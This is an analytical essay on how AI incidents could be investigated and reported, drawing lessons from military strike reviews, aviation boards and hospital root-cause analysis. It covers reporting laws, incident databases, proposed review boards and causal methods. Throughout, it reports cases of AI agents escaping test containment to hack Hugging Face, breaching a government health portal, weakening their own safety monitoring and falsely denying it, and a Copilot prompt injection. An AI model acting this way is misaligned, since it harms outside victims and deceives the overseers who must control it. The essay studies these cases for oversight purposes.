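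The military record is useful partly as evidence of how self-investigation fails. Outsiders eventually obtained enough of the military's files to find the exact steps at which cases went wrong, and few people outside an AI company have seen anything comparable. But a list of failures isn't enough to design a better system. For example, staff closed cases after a single "no" on a form. A better form might fix that, but it would leave open whether those staff should work for the command at all.

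Outsiders have also corrected the official account of several strikes, though slowly, and they have been better at establishing who died than why. Critics of an AI company will probably also find it easier to prove harm than to prove its cause, unless they can get the logs.

The military has a better method of investigation, but it doesn't normally use it for civilian deaths. When the US Air Force loses an aircraft, one board investigates only for safety and can promise witnesses confidentiality. A separate board writes the account that the public and the courts see. When a crew bombs the wrong house, there is usually a single investigation, which has to serve both learning and discipline.

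### Aviation

The Air Force's safety boards resemble civil practice. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents and is independent of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that NTSB investigators travel to the site, have full access to flight and maintenance records, and can interview the relevant staff. The board can't make rules, so it sends recommendations to the FAA and others. Because it doesn't certify aircraft, it has less to lose than the FAA from finding that one was certified carelessly.

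Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, and investigators collect both after a crash. Evidence can still be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder, which held only two hours of sound and recorded over the emergency. AI developers that delete their logs after a few weeks could lose evidence in the same way.

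Under international rules, the sole purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to apportion blame. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports in suits for damages, though they can use the factual reports that its investigators write. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers to help with the investigation. Victims' families get briefings but can't take part, so aviation is not a model for involving the people harmed.

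Confidential near-miss reporting in aviation grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA neither employs nor regulates these people, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

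According to *From Incidents to Insights*, much of the improvement in airline safety came from shared records of incidents. Better engines, navigation and training also helped, so it is hard to know how much the records contributed. Records also help only if someone analyses them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had already come close to each other there more than 15,000 times over about three years. Eighteen months after the crash, the board was still urging Congress to reconcile two competing safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

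### Medicine

Hospitals mostly investigate themselves. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires them to analyse the root causes whenever care goes badly wrong and a patient dies or suffers severe harm. They normally have 45 working days to do this. A team of staff reconstructs what happened, asks what made each step possible, and recommends changes.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such inquiries work. It covered 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services and graded each recommendation by how likely it was to have a lasting effect. A strong recommendation changes the system so that safety depends less on anyone's memory. For example, one hospital proposed altering its electronic records so that only a senior doctor could authorise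 changes to the criteria for an emergency call. A weak recommendation asks people to behave differently, for instance by attending training.

Only 6 percent of the recommendations were strong, while 51 percent were medium and 43 percent weak. About four in five investigations produced no strong recommendations. Investigators claimed in almost every report to have looked at the whole system, yet 47 percent of the causes they identified concerned people, and in 32 investigations all of them did. (This category includes poor teamwork and the patient's own condition, not only mistakes by individual staff.) The median investigation identified two causes. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with research on aviation incidents, in which human-factors experts often found 15 or 16, although finding more causes doesn't always make an investigation better.

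The study measured what investigators proposed, but not what hospitals did or whether fewer patients died. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* cites similar results from studies of 320 American and 227 Australian reports, and notes that the frequency of sentinel events has hardly changed in recent years.

Independence alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. England set up a national investigator for patient safety in 2016, modelled partly on aviation accident investigators. Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, graded 39 of its recommendations and rated 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong. This scale may be unfair to a national body, whose job is partly to change policies that hospitals then turn into more concrete measures. But the investigators said they had softened recommendations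 after recipients called them unachievable. One recipient complained of "drowning" in advice from many bodies. Neither the English investigator nor the NTSB can compel anyone to act, but the NTSB can address its recommendations to a regulator with the power to ground aircraft.

### The three fields compared

| | Air strikes | Air accidents | Serious hospital errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence? | The military, much of it secret | The investigator, who takes the recorders and wreckage | The hospital, though patients can usually see their records |
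| Can those harmed speak? | Seldom; few investigators interview them | Survivors can; families get briefings but no formal role | Often, but the hospital decides how much to ask |
| Who investigates? | Usually the command responsible | An independent agency, with the companies' help | Usually the hospital's own staff |
| Can the harm be deliberate or lawful? | Yes, some of it | Almost never | Doctors accept known risks, normally with the patient's consent |
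| Can outsiders check? | Only from public traces, unless files leak or a court releases them | Largely, because the agency publishes much of its evidence | Rarely, because many reports are confidential |
| How fast does practice change? | In weeks if a commander orders it, but the next can reverse it | In days if a regulator grounds an aircraft, in years if a law must change | Slowly and unevenly |

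### Where AI fits

AI is closer to war than to aviation in how hard it can be to establish whether anyone was harmed. Nobody disputes that an airliner has crashed, and the airline has a list of passengers. People refused a loan or a flat because of a faulty model may live in different cities, never meet and never learn why they were refused. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that providers may be unable to detect harm spread this thinly and then depend on reports from the people affected. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Customers soon notice a broken service, so the share that monitors miss is probably larger when the only sign is an unfair refusal. Airwars' practice of starting with the victims and working back to the attacker would suit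 such cases better than waiting for the company to notice.

AI developers also resemble militaries in their secrecy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as a model's written reasoning, because developers contribute to them voluntarily. Developers will cite trade secrets and users' privacy, much as militaries cite national security. The privacy argument is often good, but it supports using a trusted investigator rather than having no investigator at all.

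The military analogy is weaker in that AI errors usually don't involve an enemy. A military has to consider whether a report of dead civilians is propaganda, and whether fighters were hiding among them. A hospital whose software misses a tumour has no similar reason to doubt the patient. Some AI cases do involve deception, since hackers trick AI systems and some benefits claimants lie.

Lawful harm can also occur outside war. Suppose an agency's fraud model wrongly flags 1 percent of 200,000 honest families, and officials know this but still stop payments automatically. They have accepted that 2,000 innocent families will lose money. The officials don't intend to hurt those families, but the harm is more like anticipated collateral damage than a plane crash. An investigator would need to ask who accepted that figure and what they expected in return.

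AI errors should be easier to investigate than bombings because investigators can often run the system again, and because one fault may repeat across thousands of copies, leaving many examples. But the fault can be hard to notice when those examples are spread across many places. Suppose a model wrongly rejects one claim in 1,000 at 300 offices that each handle 2,000 claims a year. It makes 600 mistakes a year but only two per office, and each office would probably attribute its two to bad luck. Someone has to pool the cases, as CNA did with air strikes and NASA does with near misses.

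Aviation is the better guide once investigators have found such a fault. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software, responding to wrong readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Every aircraft of that model had the software. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, and regulators grounded the whole fleet within days. An AI developer can withdraw a model even faster, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering to its users. But if the developer doesn't keep the faulty version, investigators may have nothing to test.

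AI lags furthest behind aviation on near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them. In October 2026 Anthropic itself disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Other developers whose agents practise on copies of real websites also needed to hear about the error, just as TWA's pilots needed United's warning.

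### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Several people want an AI equivalent of the NTSB. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the European Union should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The investigations that followed were voluntary, and EU rules didn't require an outside investigation. The voluntary investigations produced useful lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions open.

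The most detailed American proposal comes from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a five-member board. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The NTSB has the same structure. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and examine near misses, but it would not assign legal fault. Markey argues that the public can't rely on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. AI companies let in some outside evaluators, but the companies set the scope and timetable.

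Markey's board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. It would not cover mistakes at a benefits office, a patient's misdiagnosis, or probably most of the other AI errors that harm ordinary people. If its remit were wider, it would have to investigate incidents in many industries, and no small staff could know them all. The NTSB investigates train, ship and pipeline accidents as well as aircraft accidents, but it has had decades to build that expertise.

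Other bills differ in how independent the board would be. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with heads of government agencies choosing its members. That might be quicker to set up, but members could find it awkward to criticise the agencies that chose them. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board. The White House has put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report incidents to the government. His department is a major user of AI and, as of late November, still hadn't published its own findings on Minab.

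Supporters disagree about how much power an investigator should have. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that a government agency should be able to obtain the evidence and order developers to change their security measures. Engineers may speak less freely to someone who can issue orders to their employer. But England's experience suggests that an investigator with no power may recommend only what everyone already finds acceptable. In aviation, the FAA issues the orders, so investigators don't need that power, but the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI.

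Some opponents doubt that new institutions are the answer. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress, responding to calls for AI regulation in general, complain that the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has. Better enforcement wouldn't by itself explain why an agent escaped from a test, but the complaint is a fair warning against creating a board and then neglecting it.

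The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021 to study major hacks, ran into several of these problems. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid because experts move between government and industry. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told senators that subpoenas would help when companies had a profit motive for withholding information, but another witness disagreed. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board established by statute would be harder to abolish, but it could still lose most of its staff, as the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence did.

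## How are serious AI incidents reported and counted?

An AI investigation board could only examine incidents it knew about. Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but each law covers different companies and different kinds of harm. Outside databases also collect cases, mostly from the news. Even together, these sources leave out most of the errors that cause ordinary people to lose a job, a flat or a benefit payment.

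### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. They must report a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the Act doesn't define lesser "incidents", and companies have no duty to report them.

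The other reporting duty, in Article 55, applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for their reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act itself requires the reports.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York has adopted the same definition. The first three require actual harm. The first is death or injury caused by the theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the second is death or injury caused by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which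 means a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU rules for general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
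|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
| Who receives the report | The national authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office if one company built both the model and the system | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
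| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Position in December 2026 | Formally in force, with almost nothing to apply to | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

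The deadlines are less strict than they look, because they depend on when a company learns what happened. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours will begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's deadline is harder to postpone by investigating slowly, though a company that never reads its complaints may still not have the facts.

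Under Article 73, a company that doesn't yet know everything about an incident can report on time by sending an incomplete report first and a full one later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories to the code must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also keep the documents for at least five years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

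### What is in force now

Article 73 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but it is hard to say whether the article applies because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system that reaches the market before those dates is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

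So the benefits office could wait until 2030 to comply if it already has the faulty fraud model and nobody redesigns it. Even after 2030, a hospital may see few reports about software that misses tumours, because Article 73 covers medical device incidents only when they breach fundamental rights, and separate rules cover the rest.

The authorities are not ready either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer of 2026, found that the Commission hadn't finished its guidance on Article 73 and that only a few countries had told it whom to contact. In practice, the reporting duties that matter in December 2026 are the EU's for general-purpose models and California's, both of which are aimed mainly at disasters.

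### One break-in under different laws

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how much the definitions matter. Under the EU code, a cyberattack can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. According to act legal, the obligations cover a model's whole life, including before release. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

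In California, the same break-in probably wasn't reportable. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply. An agent that leaves its test environment has evaded a control, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the incident qualifies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

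An error can also be reportable in Europe but not in California. Suppose a fraud model wrongly stops payments to hundreds of families in Europe because it treats foreign surnames as suspicious. Once the postponed rules apply, the provider would probably have to report a breach of fundamental rights. In California, however many families a similar error affected, it would be a critical safety incident only if it involved a very large model and the harm reached the law's thresholds.

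Both American laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A mistaken air strike can be lawful, so a large model could contribute to one that killed 150 people without creating a "catastrophic risk" as the laws define it. Neither state's law would be a reliable way to learn about another incident like the one in Minab.

### How the outside databases work

The best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. The OECD finds its cases by monitoring reputable news media. The other two also accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage contributions.

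Incident trackers define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD records near harm separately, as a hazard. AIAAIC's definition requires that the event "becomes public", so a benefits office's mistakes don't count as incidents if nobody outside the office hears about them.

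These databases share the main weakness of casualty recording from news and social media, which is that they miss incidents nobody has published anything about. The problem is in some ways worse for AI incidents, because Airwars can search for a funeral notice or a photograph of a ruined house, but an algorithm that refuses someone a flat leaves no such trace. News coverage also favours famous companies and strange events, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry sooner than a program that underpays 500 cleaners.

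The entries on Hugging Face show how the records are made. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, human editors write that the models "reportedly" compromised the company's systems and "allegedly" reached test solutions, and they date the events to early July. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has an AI-generated summary, a disclaimer that it isn't the OECD's official view, and an explanation of why the event was given its label. The Next Web's article puts the escape in late July, which can't be right, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. The reporter may have used the date of OpenAI's announcement. Someone compiling cases from newspapers could easily count the attack twice because the dates differ.

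The OECD monitor also has an entry for a company reorganisation, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), in which OpenAI moved a team's duties to other groups. That may well have made an accident more likely, but it is a different sort of event from a break-in. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries without reading them will count both as the same kind of event.

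### What the totals mean

Entry number 1604 in the AI Incident Database suggests that it had collected roughly 1,600 events by the summer of 2026. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month. California has no official figure yet. Its emergency office must publish its first summary on 1 January 2027, with the cases anonymised and combined. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

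None of these figures is a rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often people used the systems and what share of the errors were reported. Suppose a hypothetical database adds 200 cases one year and 400 the next, but journalists reported 10 percent of harmful events in the first year and 20 percent in the second. There would have been 2,000 such events in both years, and the increase in cases would come entirely from better reporting.

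There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. The last section imagined a model that wrongly rejects 600 claims a year across 300 offices. That could be one incident if we count faults, 300 if we count offices, or 600 if we count claims. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The EU code lets companies group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This saves paperwork, but readers can infer little about the number of victims from the number of reports.

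OpenAI's 19 cases are valuable because a developer's staff can see things that journalists can't. But OpenAI decided what to include, and nobody outside the company can check how many similar events it left out. It would also be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of a company that has published nothing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Either the two companies already knew about their breakouts or the news prompted them to look, so their earlier silence wasn't evidence that nothing had happened.

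### Where AI incidents drop out

AI incidents can go uncounted at the same stages as civilian deaths in a military's total, starting with noticing the harm and ending with publishing it. KQED reported that Hugging Face spotted and stopped the break-in without help, days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Companies pay people to watch for intruders, but nobody is paid to notice when a model wrongly rejects a rental applicant.

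News of the harm then has to reach someone who can act on it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The four sets of rules in the table wouldn't have prevented this delay, because they require reports to authorities in Europe, California or New York. A reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI knew in June what its agent had done.

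Matching a complaint to an AI system is the equivalent of matching a family's deaths to an air strike. OpenAI made the match within days in the Hugging Face case because it had records of its own tests and the victim, a technology company, could describe the attack in detail. A small charity that noticed odd activity on its website might not know which developer to ask, and each developer could search its own logs and truthfully reply that it had found nothing.

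Someone then has to judge whether AI contributed to the harm. The OECD lists the Minab strike as an AI incident, although the Pentagon still hasn't published its findings on what part, if any, software played. Article 73 sets a fairly low standard, requiring only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. But the provider applies that standard to its own product, much as a military command assesses its own strikes.

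An incident can go uncounted because of how it is classified, even when everyone agrees on the facts, as with Hugging Face in California. In October, OpenAI described two harder cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, ABC News reported. This is closer to the deception that California's law covers, but it is reportable only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A company in that position could decide in good faith not to file a report, and the state might never learn that the company had faced that decision.

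Publication is the last step that limits what the public learns about incidents. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so outsiders probably learned of many of them months later. If a company reports an incident to California but publishes nothing itself, the public may see the incident only as part of an anonymous total.

### Reporting practices the military record suggests

Someone harmed by an AI system should be able to report it without knowing which system was responsible, or even that AI was involved. Southern Command had nowhere to receive reports from Venezuela, and most benefits offices probably have no form for reporting a suspected software error. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, but its officials must review only the developers' reports and "may" review the public's. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories to the EU code must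 monitor news and incident databases and give users and third parties clear channels for reporting. Neither arrangement is much use to a family whose benefits have stopped, because the family needs a way to report the problem to the office that stopped the payments.

Such a channel may cost less than companies fear. Suppose a large developer gets 10,000 complaints a month, and each takes ten minutes to read and sort. This would take about 1,670 hours a month, or 11 full-time staff. If 1 percent turn out to be serious and take 20 hours each, the company would need 13 more. Two dozen people would be a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Abuse is a greater danger than cost, since anyone can now use AI to write thousands of plausible complaints. Staff can group near-identical reports under one case number, as Airwars groups sources, and ask for proof of identity only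 when a case goes further. Requiring proof at the start would keep out some fraudsters, but also people who fear the organisation they are complaining about.

Every report should also get a logged answer that is more precise than the coalition's "non-credible". An AI company could choose from a short list of results: accepted, probably not caused by the system, no matching use found, too little information, or not yet examined. Lawyers will worry that a victim could use an answer in court. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice. That assurance doesn't cover letters to individual complainants, so lawmakers might have to add one that does. Companies could also abuse the list by marking inconvenient reports as "too little information", so they should have to ask the complainant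 for the missing details at least once before using that answer.

When a company rejects a complaint, it should publish its reasons, including what staff searched and where the claim failed. "We found no record" means very little if the company deletes its logs after 30 days. Full reasons could expose private information or help attackers learn what the company's monitoring misses, so the complainant might get more detail than the public. The cheapest protection against empty reasons is to have outsiders recheck a random sample of rejections. If they reviewed 200 of 9,900 rejected complaints and found six that the company should have accepted, the best estimate would be about 300 wrongful rejections. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 100 to 600, but even 100 would be worth knowing about.

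Airwars grades the evidence of harm separately from the evidence of who was responsible, and AI databases could do the same. At Minab, the evidence that children died is overwhelming and the evidence that an American missile killed them is very strong, but the evidence that AI contributed is much weaker. A single grade would either understate the evidence for the deaths or overstate the evidence for AI's role. One of the classification schemes in the AI Incident Database already marks causes as "known" or "potential", though nobody has applied it to the whole collection. The main drawback is the time it would take trained reviewers. The database should not copy Airwars' rule that a case is "confirmed" only when the responsible party admits it, because a company could then prevent confirmation by not admitting responsibility.

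Giving the number of victims as a range would show how much is uncertain. An auditor who rechecked the 300 offices' claims might confirm 520 wrongful rejections and be unable to settle another 130. The auditor should then publish a figure of 520 to 650 people, along with the number of offices and the fact that they all used the same model. This takes almost no extra work. The company will quote the lower number and its critics will quote the higher one, which is acceptable as long as both are on record. Someone could also avoid the question by publishing a range as wide as "0 to 10,000", so whoever publishes a range should explain which cases remain uncertain and what evidence would settle them.

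Near misses are the hardest incidents to collect, because nobody outside the company complains. The EU code requires signatories to report patterns of near misses only when they are plausibly connected to a serious incident, by which time at least one person has been harmed. Anthropic's disclosure of the 20 accidental visa applications was voluntary. If newspapers rank companies by how many such cases they publish, other companies will learn not to disclose them. A company could also hide one alarming event by publishing it among a thousand trivial ones.

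A confidential system like the one NASA runs for pilots would reduce both problems if it had enough analysts to read the reports and they had the authority to ask questions about them. Some companies would be tempted to report real harm as a near miss to keep it secret, so confidentiality should end as soon as analysts find a victim.

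## How can the causes of a harmful AI error be established?

A report of harm rarely explains why the harm happened, and AI companies have no settled procedure for finding out. In 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted that a draft of the EU's code of practice required companies to analyse the root causes of serious incidents but didn't describe how. Investigators can borrow most of the steps from inquiries into air strikes, plane crashes and hospital errors. They preserve the evidence, establish the timeline, and confirm the harm from sources other than the AI system. They then work out what information the system and the people each had, test the possible causes, and look for checks that failed or were missing. Finally, they recommend changes and find out whether the changes work.

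In an invented example, a hospital's medication list gives a patient's dose of a drug as 50 mg a day. A specialist cut the dose to 5 mg three months ago, but the letter about the change is in another part of her record and nobody updated the list. An AI assistant that drafts prescriptions proposes 50 mg. A clinician with 11 patients waiting approves it, and the patient becomes seriously ill.

### Copy the evidence before repairing anything

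The staff must treat the patient first and then protect everyone else, perhaps by switching the assistant off. Both steps can destroy evidence. For example, someone will rightly correct the medication list within the hour, and unless the software keeps old versions, nobody can then prove what the assistant read. So the hospital needs someone on every shift who can copy the relevant records before anyone changes them. The table lists the records roughly in the order they are likely to be lost.

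| Record | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources, with the date of each entry | What information the assistant had and how old it was | Staff correct the list |
| The clinician's screen and actions | Whether the screen showed a date or a warning, and how long the clinician looked at it | The software logs the approval but not the display |
| People's memories | Why they trusted the proposal and what interrupted them | Colleagues compare stories, and temporary staff leave |
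| Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and written reasoning | What the assistant received, looked up and produced | The developer or hospital deletes logs automatically |
| Model version, settings and surrounding software | Whether investigators can run the same system again | An update replaces the model |
| Staffing and workload | Whether the clinician had time to check | The rota shows who was due to work, not who was absent |
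| Change logs, test results and contracts | Who knew of a weakness and who was supposed to fix it | They usually survive, but each organisation holds only some of them |

(A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a search of the patient's letters.)

The developer may have fewer records than the hospital expects. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some customers to store nothing. A hospital might well want such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy, but it would then have to keep the logs itself. The paper recommends storing complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and keeping logs longer from the start where errors are more likely or more serious,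 which would surely include prescribing.

### What happened, and what each person had to go on

The record system, the assistant and the pharmacy may each have their own clock. A two-minute difference between them could make it look as if the clinician approved the dose before the assistant proposed it. Investigators should convert every time to one clock, and mark whether each time came from a machine or from someone's memory.

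The assistant's log can show that it proposed 50 mg, but investigators need the pharmacy's dispensing record, the nurse's chart and a blood test to establish whether the patient swallowed it. Her family may know that she had already taken a tablet at home. The doctors treating her must also consider whether her disease could have made her ill without the drug. Investigators should then search for other patients whose lists conflict with a later letter, since the same error may have harmed people who never complained.

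Next, investigators record separately what the assistant received and what the clinician saw. The assistant's search may not have returned the specialist's letter, or it may have returned the letter while the clinician's screen showed only "50 mg daily" and an approve button. The clinician may have assumed that the assistant had checked the letters, much as staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about the school in Minab. As at Kunduz, they need to find out why the decision seemed reasonable at the time.

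### Sorting the possible causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell and two co-authors present a framework for producing hypotheses that investigators can test. It groups possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent, and include its training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the ordinary code that connects the model to its users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or misleading information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The term doesn't imply that an AI system has a mind like a person's.

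Here is how the hospital could use it.

| Group | Possible cause of the tenfold dose | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's instructions treat the medication list as authoritative | The instructions, and reruns with different wording |
| Context | The list was out of date, or the search didn't return the letter | Dated copies of the record and the search log |
| Observation | The assistant received the letter, but nothing in its output reflects it | The complete input and the written reasoning |
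| Understanding | The output treats the letter as being about another drug | The written reasoning |
| Decision | The output mentions the conflict and proposes the higher dose anyway | The written reasoning and the final proposal |
| Action | The assistant's text says 5 mg, but the order form receives 50 | The tool call to the ordering system |

Several rows could apply at once, because system or contextual factors usually contribute to a cognitive error. Without the internal records, outsiders often can't tell which ones apply. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. The public accounts don't show whether Copilot failed to separate the email's hidden instructions from the user's requests, or identified the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway.

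The framework concentrates on the agent, so it has no obvious place for the hurried clinician or the understaffed ward. Sidhu and colleagues partly address this by proposing that organisations also preserve records of their own context, including design changes after release, documented safeguards, and how staff approve decisions or refer them upwards. In the hospital's case, those records might show that managers stopped requiring a second signature when they introduced the assistant.

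### Drawing a fault tree

Fault-tree analysis shows which causes of an accident had to occur together, which a simple list of causes doesn't. Engineers at Bell Labs developed it in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top and asks what could have directly produced it. The analyst joins these causes with an AND gate if all of them had to happen, or with an OR gate if any one would have been enough. The analyst then repeats the question for each branch until reaching events that somebody can check.

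The top event in the hospital's tree is a patient receiving ten times her dose. An AND gate below it has three branches: the assistant proposes the dose, the clinician approves it, and the pharmacy's software lets it through. The first branch leads to an OR gate, because the proposal could come from an old list or from something else, such as a misplaced decimal point.

With probabilities, the tree can also estimate how often the accident should happen. Suppose the assistant proposes a tenfold dose in one order out of 2,000, clinicians approve one in five of those, and the pharmacy's software misses one in 50. If the three failures are independent:

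1/2,000 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 1/500,000

A hospital with 100,000 orders a year would expect one such accident every five years. But suppose nearly all the wrong proposals come from old medication lists, and the pharmacy's software checks doses against the same lists. The software will then approve almost all of those proposals, and the hospital should expect about ten accidents a year. The second check looks independent but repeats the first one's mistake, as the radio confirmations did at Kunduz.

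Fault trees are limited to the causes somebody thought of. They also treat each event as either happening or not happening, whereas an AI system may make a mistake in some runs and avoid it in others with the same input.

### Running the error again

Because AI outputs vary, investigators need to run the case many times. They should use an isolated copy of the system, so that no test prescription reaches a real patient. Suppose they give the assistant the original request and the old list 200 times, and it proposes the tenfold dose 164 times, or 82 percent. They then change only the list, so that it says 5 mg, and run it another 200 times. Now it makes the error three times, or 1.5 percent. The share of the errors that the correction removes is:

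(0.82 − 0.015) / 0.82 ≈ 0.98

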